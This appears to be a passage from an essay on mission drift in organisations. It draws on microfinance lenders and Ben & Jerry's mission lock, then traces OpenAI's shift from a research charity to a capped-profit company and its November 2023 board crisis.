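*Reinterpretation* means keeping the words of a claim while changing what people take them to require. Grimes and colleagues describe a similar process, "justifying", in which leaders argue that a new course fits the existing mission. They also describe "abstracting", in which leaders broaden the claim to cover both old and new activities, as Apple Computer did when it became Apple. If broadening removes words that ruled something out, the company has abandoned that narrower claim, even if it keeps the rest. Reinterpretation is sometimes reasonable, because people who write a promise cannot foresee every case. For example, a company that promised a month of outside tests for every upgrade probably doesn't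 need them for one that only fixes spelling mistakes.

*Decoupling* means keeping a commitment in words or formal structure while daily practice departs from it. Grimes and colleagues give the example of large oil companies that heavily advertise their alternative energy investments, though these are a small part of the business. Decoupling differs from reinterpretation in that the practice matches no reading of the promise that the company would defend in public. The developer in the example could defend leaving out upgrades, but it could hardly defend asking for test results that it had no time to read.

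Abandonment is at least visible, so people who relied on the promise can respond. Decoupling, in which a company leaves a commitment on its website but stops acting on it, can go on for years. Outsiders mostly depend on court records, leaked documents or former employees to discover it, so they may class a commitment as kept and have to correct this later.

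## Microfinance lenders and Ben & Jerry's: two precedents outside AI

Microfinance, the business of making small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away, has become the best-studied test of a social mission under commercial pressure because outsiders can get figures that show whether lenders still do what they promised. Such figures are rarely available for other companies. Many microfinance lenders started as charities and later became commercial companies. Hundreds of them do similar work and keep comparable accounts. Poor people tend to borrow small sums, so a rise in a lender's average loan may be a sign that it is serving fewer of them.

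Microfinance lenders with investors to satisfy are tempted to leave poorer borrowers because a small loan costs about as much to make as a large one. Whatever the loan's size, an officer has to meet the borrower, judge whether she can repay and collect the instalments. If this work costs $50 and the lender earns 20% on each loan after paying for its own funds, a $200 loan to a street vendor brings in $40 and loses $10, while a $2,000 loan to a shopkeeper brings in $400 and makes $350.

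### Two lenders in Bolivia

Banco Solidario (BancoSol) and Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes were among the first charitable lenders to turn commercial, in Bolivia in the 1990s. Battilana and Dorado compared the two in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010) to find out how an organisation can combine development work with banking when it has no model to copy.

BancoSol hired experienced people as loan officers, some from social work and similar fields and others from banks, and its training appealed to the mission they were supposed to share. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little or no work experience and taught them the job from the beginning, emphasising how to make and collect loans well.

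BancoSol hired former social workers and former bankers, so each loan officer already had half the skills the bank needed. But the two groups disagreed about what a good loan officer does, and each had a professional identity to defend. The conflict became serious enough to disrupt the bank's work. At Los Andes, few people arrived with a competing idea of the job. Its loan officers came to see themselves as people who were good at microfinance, which didn't require them to choose between being bankers and being social workers.

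Battilana and Dorado conclude that a new kind of hybrid organisation needs a common identity that balances the logics it combines, and that hiring and early training are the crucial means of creating one. This is a more specific claim than the general case for selective hiring. BancoSol also hired selectively, and many of its recruits cared about the poor, but it chose them for qualities they already had, whereas Los Andes chose people for their potential to develop through training.

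The study also complicates Varendh-Mansson and colleagues' idea that arguments between people with different goals protect a mission. At BancoSol, such arguments did more harm than good. Perhaps they help only when both sides already agree on what the organisation is and are disputing a particular case. A comparison of two lenders can't settle that, and these two differed in more than their hiring. Los Andes's method also slows expansion, because novices take time to train.

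### What happened to the average loan

Across the industry, the evidence of drift is weaker than critics supposed. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used data covering 11 years, from 379 lenders in 74 countries. Its main measure was average loan size, but it also examined whether lenders made group or individual loans, whether they mainly served villages or towns, and whether they favoured women. Group loans, for which borrowers vouch for one another, usually reach poorer people than individual loans do, and villages are usually poorer than towns.

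The study followed the same lenders over time and used statistical instruments to separate cause from effect, because large loans can produce high profits as well as result from the pursuit of them. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not shifted towards individual loans or urban customers. But higher average profit and higher average cost both tended to increase loan size and to move lenders towards individual loans and urban customers.

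The pressure was real, although the industry had not drifted. Mersland and Strøm recommended more attention to cost efficiency. In the example above, cutting the cost per loan from $50 to $30 would turn the $10 loss on the street vendor's loan into a $10 profit, so the lender would no longer have to choose between lending to her and satisfying its investors.

The finding is limited because the sample contains only lenders that had obtained an outside rating, which are likely to be better run and more interested in attracting investors than most. An industry average can also stay flat while some lenders move towards richer customers and others move away from them.

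Average loan size is also hard to interpret. *On mission drift in microfinance institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) starts from the usual assumption that a small average loan indicates poor customers, and shows how easily outsiders can mistake cross-subsidy for drift. If a lender with 10,000 street vendors who each borrow $200 adds 2,000 shopkeepers who each borrow $2,000, its average loan rises from $200 to $500. On the first set of costs above, it loses $100,000 on the vendors and makes $700,000 on the shopkeepers. It still serves all the vendors and could use the surplus to reach more of them. But it could also pay the surplus out as dividends or start turning vendors away, and the average loan would look much the same for a while.

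Lenders also keep first loans small to limit their own risk and lend more to customers who repay. This is one reason CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* calls it a serious mistake to treat a rising average loan size as proof of drift. (CGAP is a research and policy organisation that works on poor people's access to finance.) A better measure would be whether the number of poor customers is growing.

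### A sale with conditions

The Bolivian lenders had to combine two purposes in one organisation. When Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, sold itself to a multinational, it tried to preserve its purpose by writing it into the sale contract.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. The company campaigned on issues such as military spending and, according to CNN (2000), gave 7.5% of its profits to charity. In 1999 it had sales of $237 million and operating income of $13.5 million, according to Unilever (2000). Unilever, a consumer goods group, agreed in April 2000 to buy the company for $326 million, about 24 times its 1999 operating income.

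Social entrepreneurs often say that the law forced Ben & Jerry's board to sell to Unilever because a listed company must take the highest bid. Page and Katz (2012) quote a lawyer's version of this account and dispute it. The founders said they would have preferred to stay independent. In a joint statement carried by Food Online (2000), they also said that Unilever had signed on "enthusiastically" to their social mission.

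Unilever had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. Several rivals wanted the brand, and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, said in a January 2026 court filing that Unilever had told its chief counsel to design a governance structure that would make its bid stand out. The founders therefore got their mission lock when their bargaining position was strongest. The merger agreement, attached to Cohen (2022), *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, gives one reason for the deal as the buyer being "uniquely positioned" to further the company's three-part mission, which covers its ice cream, its finances and its social aims.

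Section 6.14 of the agreement created an independent board. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) sets out the board's powers as the directors understand them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Independent directors held the majority and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the others requested it in writing. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

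Food Online reported that two members of the board could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. Unilever's counsel later said "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," describing the board as permanent.

### The West Bank decision and the lawsuits

For about twenty years the arrangement seems to have worked. In their brief, the directors credit the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but Greenfield, who later quit in anger, also said that the brand had spoken out freely for more than two decades under Unilever. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the contract, because Unilever had bought a brand whose activism helped to sell ice cream and may rarely have wanted to stop it.

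In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Some American states responded by selling or restricting their public funds' holdings in Unilever, so a decision about one small market affected the whole group's shareholders. According to the directors' brief, Unilever at first supported the decision but later sold the brand's rights in the territory without the board's consent. The independent directors sued in July 2022.

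The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, pay $5 million to organisations that the board's chair would choose, and pay $20 million to a company that supports Palestinian farmers. The lock had therefore given the directors enough legal standing to extract money and new promises, but the settlement did not undo the sale.

In 2024 Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued Unilever again, alleging that it had blocked the company's call for a ceasefire in Gaza and the company's planned criticism of President Trump, and had ousted a Ben & Jerry's chief executive for cooperating with the board. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

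Greenfield left in September 2025, after 47 years. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the merger agreement had enshrined the company's values "in perpetuity", but that the independence it protected was gone. Like the old guard in the Stanford study, he left once he thought the founders' model had been lost. He also meant his departure as a protest, and chose its timing and wording to attract attention.

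### Under Magnum

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which gave Ben & Jerry's an owner that sold almost nothing but ice cream. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake in the new company, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

That winter, new rules limited the independent board's directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. This removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026, six of the eight members had left. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) described the remaining two as linked to Magnum and Unilever.

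According to Marrow, Magnum's position is that the changes were standard corporate governance and consistent with the merger agreement. This has some merit, since nine years is a common limit for independent directors. But the agreement forbade the owner to remove independent directors unless their colleagues requested it, and a term limit that counts past service has the same effect as removal. This is a clear case of reinterpretation, because the clause kept its wording but now let the owner declare ineligible a director it could not dismiss.

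In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, in New York, dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled mainly on who could sue, and did not find that Unilever had honoured the mission. He held that the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules. The two claims that survived in full concern payments that Unilever allegedly missed under the 2022 settlement.

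Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and announced a plan to replace its foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had added the directors improperly (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required.

The foundation was also short of money. It had asked to join the lawsuit in December 2025, after the payments stopped (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). In July 2026 it warned that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December the foundation said it would close by the end of the year, which Magnum called a "mischaracterization"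 (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

The brand still campaigns publicly. In September 2026 a spokesperson listed recent campaigns on immigration enforcement, voting rights, refugees and transgender rights for Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), and pointed to a post two days earlier that criticised the Trump administration over postal voting. One new flavour came with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". Few companies owned by a multinational would take up any of these causes. But Gaza, the subject of the blocked ceasefire call, was not on the spokesperson's list. Control over the choice of causes seems to have shifted. The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, told Brady, "The management team is running the business."

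The business is doing well, with revenue above $1 billion and growth of 9% in the first nine months of 2026. In October, Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reported that Cohen and Greenfield were looking for a way to make the company employee-owned. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale.

### What the mission lock could not do

The lock protected things that a board can preserve with a veto. For example, a recipe stays the same if nobody approves a new one, and a factory stays open while the owner waits for a dispute to die down. The lock also let the directors sue, which led to the 2022 settlement.

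It did much less to protect the brand's freedom to speak. An owner that employs the staff and controls the budget can delay a statement for a week, which can remove most of its effect, and a court can do little to repair that two years later. The board's powers also covered the social mission, which had no clear limits. The directors saw the West Bank decision as a human rights policy, while Unilever saw it as a decision about where to sell ice cream, and both descriptions were accurate.

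The lock was weakest in its enforcement. In 2000 the founders could point to two directors with a right to sue, but in 2026 a judge found that the independent directors as a group had no right to sue on the company's behalf. Both can be true if the right belonged to particular seats, but then it was fragile. The directors and the foundation were also meant to check the owner while depending on it. The directors needed it to respect the rules about their own membership, and the foundation needed its money.

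Magnum, by contrast, accused Mittal in September 2026 of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, a board that picks its own successors and that nobody else can dismiss is hard to correct if it behaves badly, and stronger protections for Ben & Jerry's board would have made that problem worse.

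### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers resemble BancoSol more than Los Andes because they combine safety researchers, who often have academic habits and long-standing worries about the technology, with salespeople and product managers from large technology firms. Los Andes could avoid that mixture because a graduate can learn to be a loan officer fairly quickly. A developer competing at the frontier needs people who can already do the research, and these people have already formed opinions by the time they join.

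Drift and cross-subsidy are almost exactly as hard to tell apart in AI developers as in microfinance lenders. A developer that sells coding tools to pay for safety research may be like a lender whose loans to shopkeepers support its loans to street vendors, or it may just be a software company that describes itself as something more. The share of its budget spent on safety doesn't distinguish the two cases, just as average loan size doesn't for lenders. It would help to know whether the safety work is growing in absolute terms and whether it is keeping pace with the dangers of what the developer sells. But AI has no measure as convenient as loan size, there are only a few frontier developers, and they do not publish comparable accounts of their safety work.

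The Ben & Jerry's case suggests three questions to ask about any mission lock: who can enforce it, who chooses the enforcers and who pays them. These questions apply to the trust that elects directors at Anthropic and to the conditions that state attorneys general set for OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI neither appoints nor funds the attorneys general, and Ben & Jerry's had no such independent enforcer on its side.

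A public benefit corporation's board that wants to refuse a rich buyer is now in a stronger legal position than Ben & Jerry's board believed it was in. Delaware normally requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price for shareholders. On 29 July 2026, a Delaware court held that directors of public benefit corporations are exempt from that duty. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) describes the ruling as the first on the question. The exemption allows a board to put its mission ahead of the price but does not stop it from selling.

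The largest difference between Ben & Jerry's and frontier AI developers is the scale of capital. Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's funding round of March 2025 was more than 120 times as large. Ben & Jerry's was profitable, so it could have continued without a buyer. A frontier developer has to keep raising money from investors, who can ask for changes to its mission lock each time, whereas the founders of Ben & Jerry's negotiated theirs once.

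The other difference is how fast the companies grow. Ben & Jerry's sales took 27 years to rise from $237 million to about $1 billion, an average of 5% to 6% a year, which left plenty of time for experienced employees to teach new ones. A developer that doubles its staff every year does not have that time. Courts also move too slowly to keep up with AI developers. The Ben & Jerry's directors fell out with their owner in 2021 and still had no final judgment at the end of 2026, while a frontier developer may release and retire several generations of models in five years.

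## OpenAI from 2015 to 2022: from research charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders announced what kind of organisation it was before it had a product, customers or investors. In its launch statement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher from Google, became research director.

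The founders defined OpenAI largely by contrast with Google, and from the start its identity included the argument that it should develop AI before a less careful rival did. In an email quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit".

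The legal form was less settled than the launch statement implied. Three weeks before the launch, Musk emailed Altman that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better (email published in OpenAI, 2024).

### What "open" meant, and what the donors gave

The launch statement promised that OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation added that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The wording on publishing and open source left OpenAI a lot of discretion, since it did not require researchers to publish and "when applicable" could exclude almost anything. Outsiders understood the commitment as firmer. For example, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham,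 2015) reported that OpenAI would make any advances public.

The founders privately had a narrower idea of openness. In November 2015, Altman planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) revealed this exchange in March of that year, after Musk had sued. The launch statement may also have been more cautious at first. The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) says AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", while the version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

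OpenAI's image therefore differed from its founders' plan almost immediately. Grimes and colleagues define mission drift by comparing an organisation's conduct with its image, so OpenAI would appear to drift even if it did exactly what Sutskever had described. But OpenAI encouraged the broader reading. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, it said that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Fortune, 2026).

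The launch statement also said funders had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put the donations it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of the pledge. Musk gave about $38 million of that.

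### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. Under the Charter, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

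The first set of commitments concerns who benefits. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's good and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, but humanity cannot sue, so in practice this was a statement of attitude. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised only to minimise the resulting conflicts of interest, not to avoid them.

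In a clause on technical leadership, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. This commitment makes expensive research part of the mission instead of restraining OpenAI, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted much of the case for raising money.

On cooperation, the Charter says that OpenAI publishes most of its research but expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it publishes. It does not mention commercial reasons for publishing less. In the same month, Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a congressional hearing that the nonprofit's contributions included new algorithms, their code and tools for other researchers (Clark, 2018).

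The Charter's most unusual commitment is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

Honouring this promise could require OpenAI to give up nearly all of its business, and OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met. Its leaders would have to judge a rival's values and its progress towards a goal that nobody knew how to measure, and they would have a strong incentive to decide that the rival fell short. OpenAI's founders had set out to beat Google, so they were unlikely to accept Google as value-aligned. No project publicly met the conditions by the end of 2022.

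Nobody outside OpenAI could clearly enforce the Charter. The nonprofit's board could act on it. State attorneys general could also intervene, but they would start from the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI argued in Musk's lawsuit that donors had no standing to sue, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Musk still lost in May because the jury found that he had sued too late, SFist reports.

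### The talks about a for-profit company

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Their system for playing the video game Dota 2 improved as they gave it more computing power, and a single experiment already used thousands of processor cores. In an email that July, Sutskever asked to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. The next day, according to a message Brockman sent at the time, Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be.

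The founders spent the next weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Emails and messages published by OpenAI show that Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares and initial control, and OpenAI says he also wanted to be chief executive. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the venture on 15 September. Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. They also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return influence their own decisions. Musk replied that they should leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

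Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained, became the most damaging exhibits in the lawsuit. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

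Musk argues that his co-founders kept his support by promising to stay a nonprofit while they planned a company that would make them rich. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, his lawyer accuses them of "knowingly false assurances". Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion when he testified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

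OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives longer extracts and interprets them differently. According to OpenAI, Musk had wanted a for-profit company too, and the talks failed because the others refused him control. It says Brockman's remark about a lie referred to a formal commitment that Musk was demanding and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave. Their notes rank a public benefit corporation first, a well-funded nonprofit second and leaving OpenAI third, so they had not ruled out staying a charity.

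The longer extracts make it less likely that there was a settled plan to deceive Musk. But they don't account for the assurances he was getting in the same months, when Brockman said he would like to keep the nonprofit structure while privately preferring something else. Musk doesn't look like the charity's defender either, because he demanded that OpenAI stay a nonprofit only after his own plan for a company had failed.

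The founders wrote these notes and emails at the time, so they can show whether an identity claim binds people. Less than two years after the launch, all four founders were prepared to give up a purely nonprofit OpenAI. Brockman did write that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without Musk, but the obligation he had in mind was to Musk, not to the public. He valued the nonprofit form partly for what it did for OpenAI's image. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit.

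The others nevertheless kept to their principle that no one person should control AGI and refused Musk's terms, even though they lost a major donor by doing so. Their motives were mixed, since Brockman also noted that the terms would ruin "the economics" for them.

Musk left the board in February 2018, after failing to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla. Weeks later, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an "open effort" so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

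### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) announced the new structure that March. It created a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes, and put the nonprofit's board in control of it. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company because it limited how much each investor could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

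An early investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. If her stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion goes to the nonprofit, but if it would have earned $600 million, she keeps all of it. The cap therefore matters only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. According to the court order on FindLaw, the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after OpenAI LP reached a total cap of more than $250 billion. OpenAI said AGI would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff.

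OpenAI lowered the multiple for later investors, although Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop it from later raising the multiple from 100 to 1,000. Microsoft's first $1 billion, in July 2019, gave it a right to up to $20 billion in profits, a multiple of 20. Its next $2 billion, in March 2021, had a limit of $12 billion, a multiple of six. This fits Altman's remark that year, quoted in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, that the cap was in "single digits now".

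Several rules protected the nonprofit's control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI LP's duty to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes at one time, and directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules were stronger than those of an ordinary start-up. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's board, OpenAI's directors controlled the whole business, including its finances.

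But the nonprofit also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the company. From then on, the directors were supervising people who owned stakes in a business that depended on Microsoft. Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for OpenAI and be its only supplier of cloud computing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders". The rules about directors' votes did not limit the employees' power to leave or Microsoft's power to withhold computing.

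OpenAI said in March 2019 that its daily work would not change and that it would focus "exclusively" on developing technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI, but it launched a commercial product 15 months later.

### From publication to paid access

OpenAI's first prominent retreat from openness came in February 2019, before it had a product to sell. It announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version, warning that people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

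OpenAI handled GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger, differently. In June 2020 it launched an API, a service through which customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and pay for the reply without receiving a copy of the model. OpenAI said that income from the API would pay for research, and that it could cut off customers who misused the model, which it could not do once copies were public. It also said that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model anyway. In September Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which Musk said seemed "like the opposite of open".

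The board's planned veto over dangerous releases, Sutskever's email and the Charter's forecast of less publishing all came before OpenAI had revenue to protect, so the safety reason was not an excuse invented for the API. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 also fits a safety motive better than a commercial one. OpenAI may have welcomed the publicity, but withholding the model earned it no sales, and it gave the full model away within nine months.

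By 2020, however, OpenAI had a commercial reason not to open-source its models that would have been enough on its own. The July 2019 agreement gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. This restriction lasted for a fixed term, whereas a safety restriction should last as long as the danger does. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing would fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence contrary to its mission. In April 2020, two months before the API, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing a promise to seek to "open source" its technology with a promise to seek to "distribute" it.

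Safety and revenue were both reasons to offer GPT-3 through an API, so that choice doesn't show which mattered more. A better test is a model that is no longer especially dangerous to publish but is still worth money. GPT-3 came close to this in July 2022, when an international group of researchers published BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download. BLOOM was weaker, so publishing GPT-3 might still have added some risk, but much less than in 2020. OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-3 and did not publish it. In September 2022 it published Whisper, a speech recognition model, but Whisper was fairly harmless and OpenAI was not yet selling it, so either motive would explain that choice. On balance, safety seems a good explanation for OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 but a poor one for its still withholding GPT-3 in late 2022.

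### What became of each promise

| Promise | Position at the end of 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No single person controls AGI (2017 talks) | The founders gave up a major donor over it | Kept, with mixed motives |
| Freedom from financial obligations (2015) | Investors and staff had claims on profits | Abandoned openly in 2019 |
| Seeking to open source technology (2015) | OpenAI had removed the phrase from its certificate | Abandoned in 2020 |
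| "Open" in the name | It now meant wide access to the technology | Reinterpreted |
| Less publishing because of safety and security (2018) | A contract had also restricted release for commercial reasons | Partly decoupled |
| No commercial products before safe AGI (2019) | OpenAI sold access to its models | Abandoned in 2020 |
| Control by the nonprofit's board (2019) | The board had not openly defied investors or staff | Untested |
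| Stopping to assist a safer project (2018) | No project had publicly met the conditions | Untested |

The entry on publishing is the most debatable. OpenAI said in the Charter that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, which was not quite a promise. But a reader in 2018 could not have learned from the Charter that a supplier would soon be able to prevent a release.

Of OpenAI's changes, the new meaning of "open" seems the most sincere, since Sutskever had already described it in 2016. It also helped OpenAI commercially, because the company can charge for access. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, fitted the new meaning because it was free to use but nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model behind it. Some senior staff had left by then, several of them to found Anthropic.

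### Whether a charity could have paid

The best defence of OpenAI's choices is that a charity could not pay for the computing its mission required. Donors gave $133.2 million over five years, while Microsoft committed more than seven times as much in a single agreement. Brockman reported in January 2018 that the people he approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk, who could have given far more than he did, told his former colleagues in December 2018 that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". If OpenAI had stayed a pure charity, it would probably have fallen behind the leading developers and lost any influence over how others built AGI. It instead accepted investment with capped returns and left a nonprofit board in charge.

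This is a strong argument for raising capital, but it depends on the belief that OpenAI had to be at the frontier. The Charter says that helping others to build safe AGI would fulfil the mission, and a charity with $133 million could have done a lot of safety research. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Commercial pressure at that point therefore came more from the founders' ambition to match Google than from any threat to OpenAI's survival.

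The need for computing explains why OpenAI sought investors, but not why the caps had to be so high or why a model had to stay closed for a year. Investors may have insisted on these terms, but neither side's published documents establish whether they did. More generous donations would only have postponed the funding shortage. If donors had paid the full $1 billion they pledged in 2015, they would have matched Microsoft's first investment, but Microsoft invested another $2 billion less than two years later.

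## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: the board crisis, the restructuring and the mission's wording

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made OpenAI's unusual structure more consequential but did not change it. Microsoft invested a further $10 billion within a few months. The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the mission, without a vote by investors, and it used that power in November 2023.

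### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members, Sutskever and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. They wrote in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

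On Saturday investors and senior employees pressed the directors to reinstate Altman. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic over the weekend, but no merger resulted. Late on Sunday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

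On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for them all. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the total soon passed 700. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's Kevin Scott promised to match employees' pay.

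The board gave in late on Tuesday 21 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the other three directors who had voted against Altman left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board.

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed his dismissal. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders cannot check this because the review produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's account of a New Yorker investigation. A former director quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The two accounts are compatible,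 because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive says cannot supervise his work on safety.

### What the staff were defending

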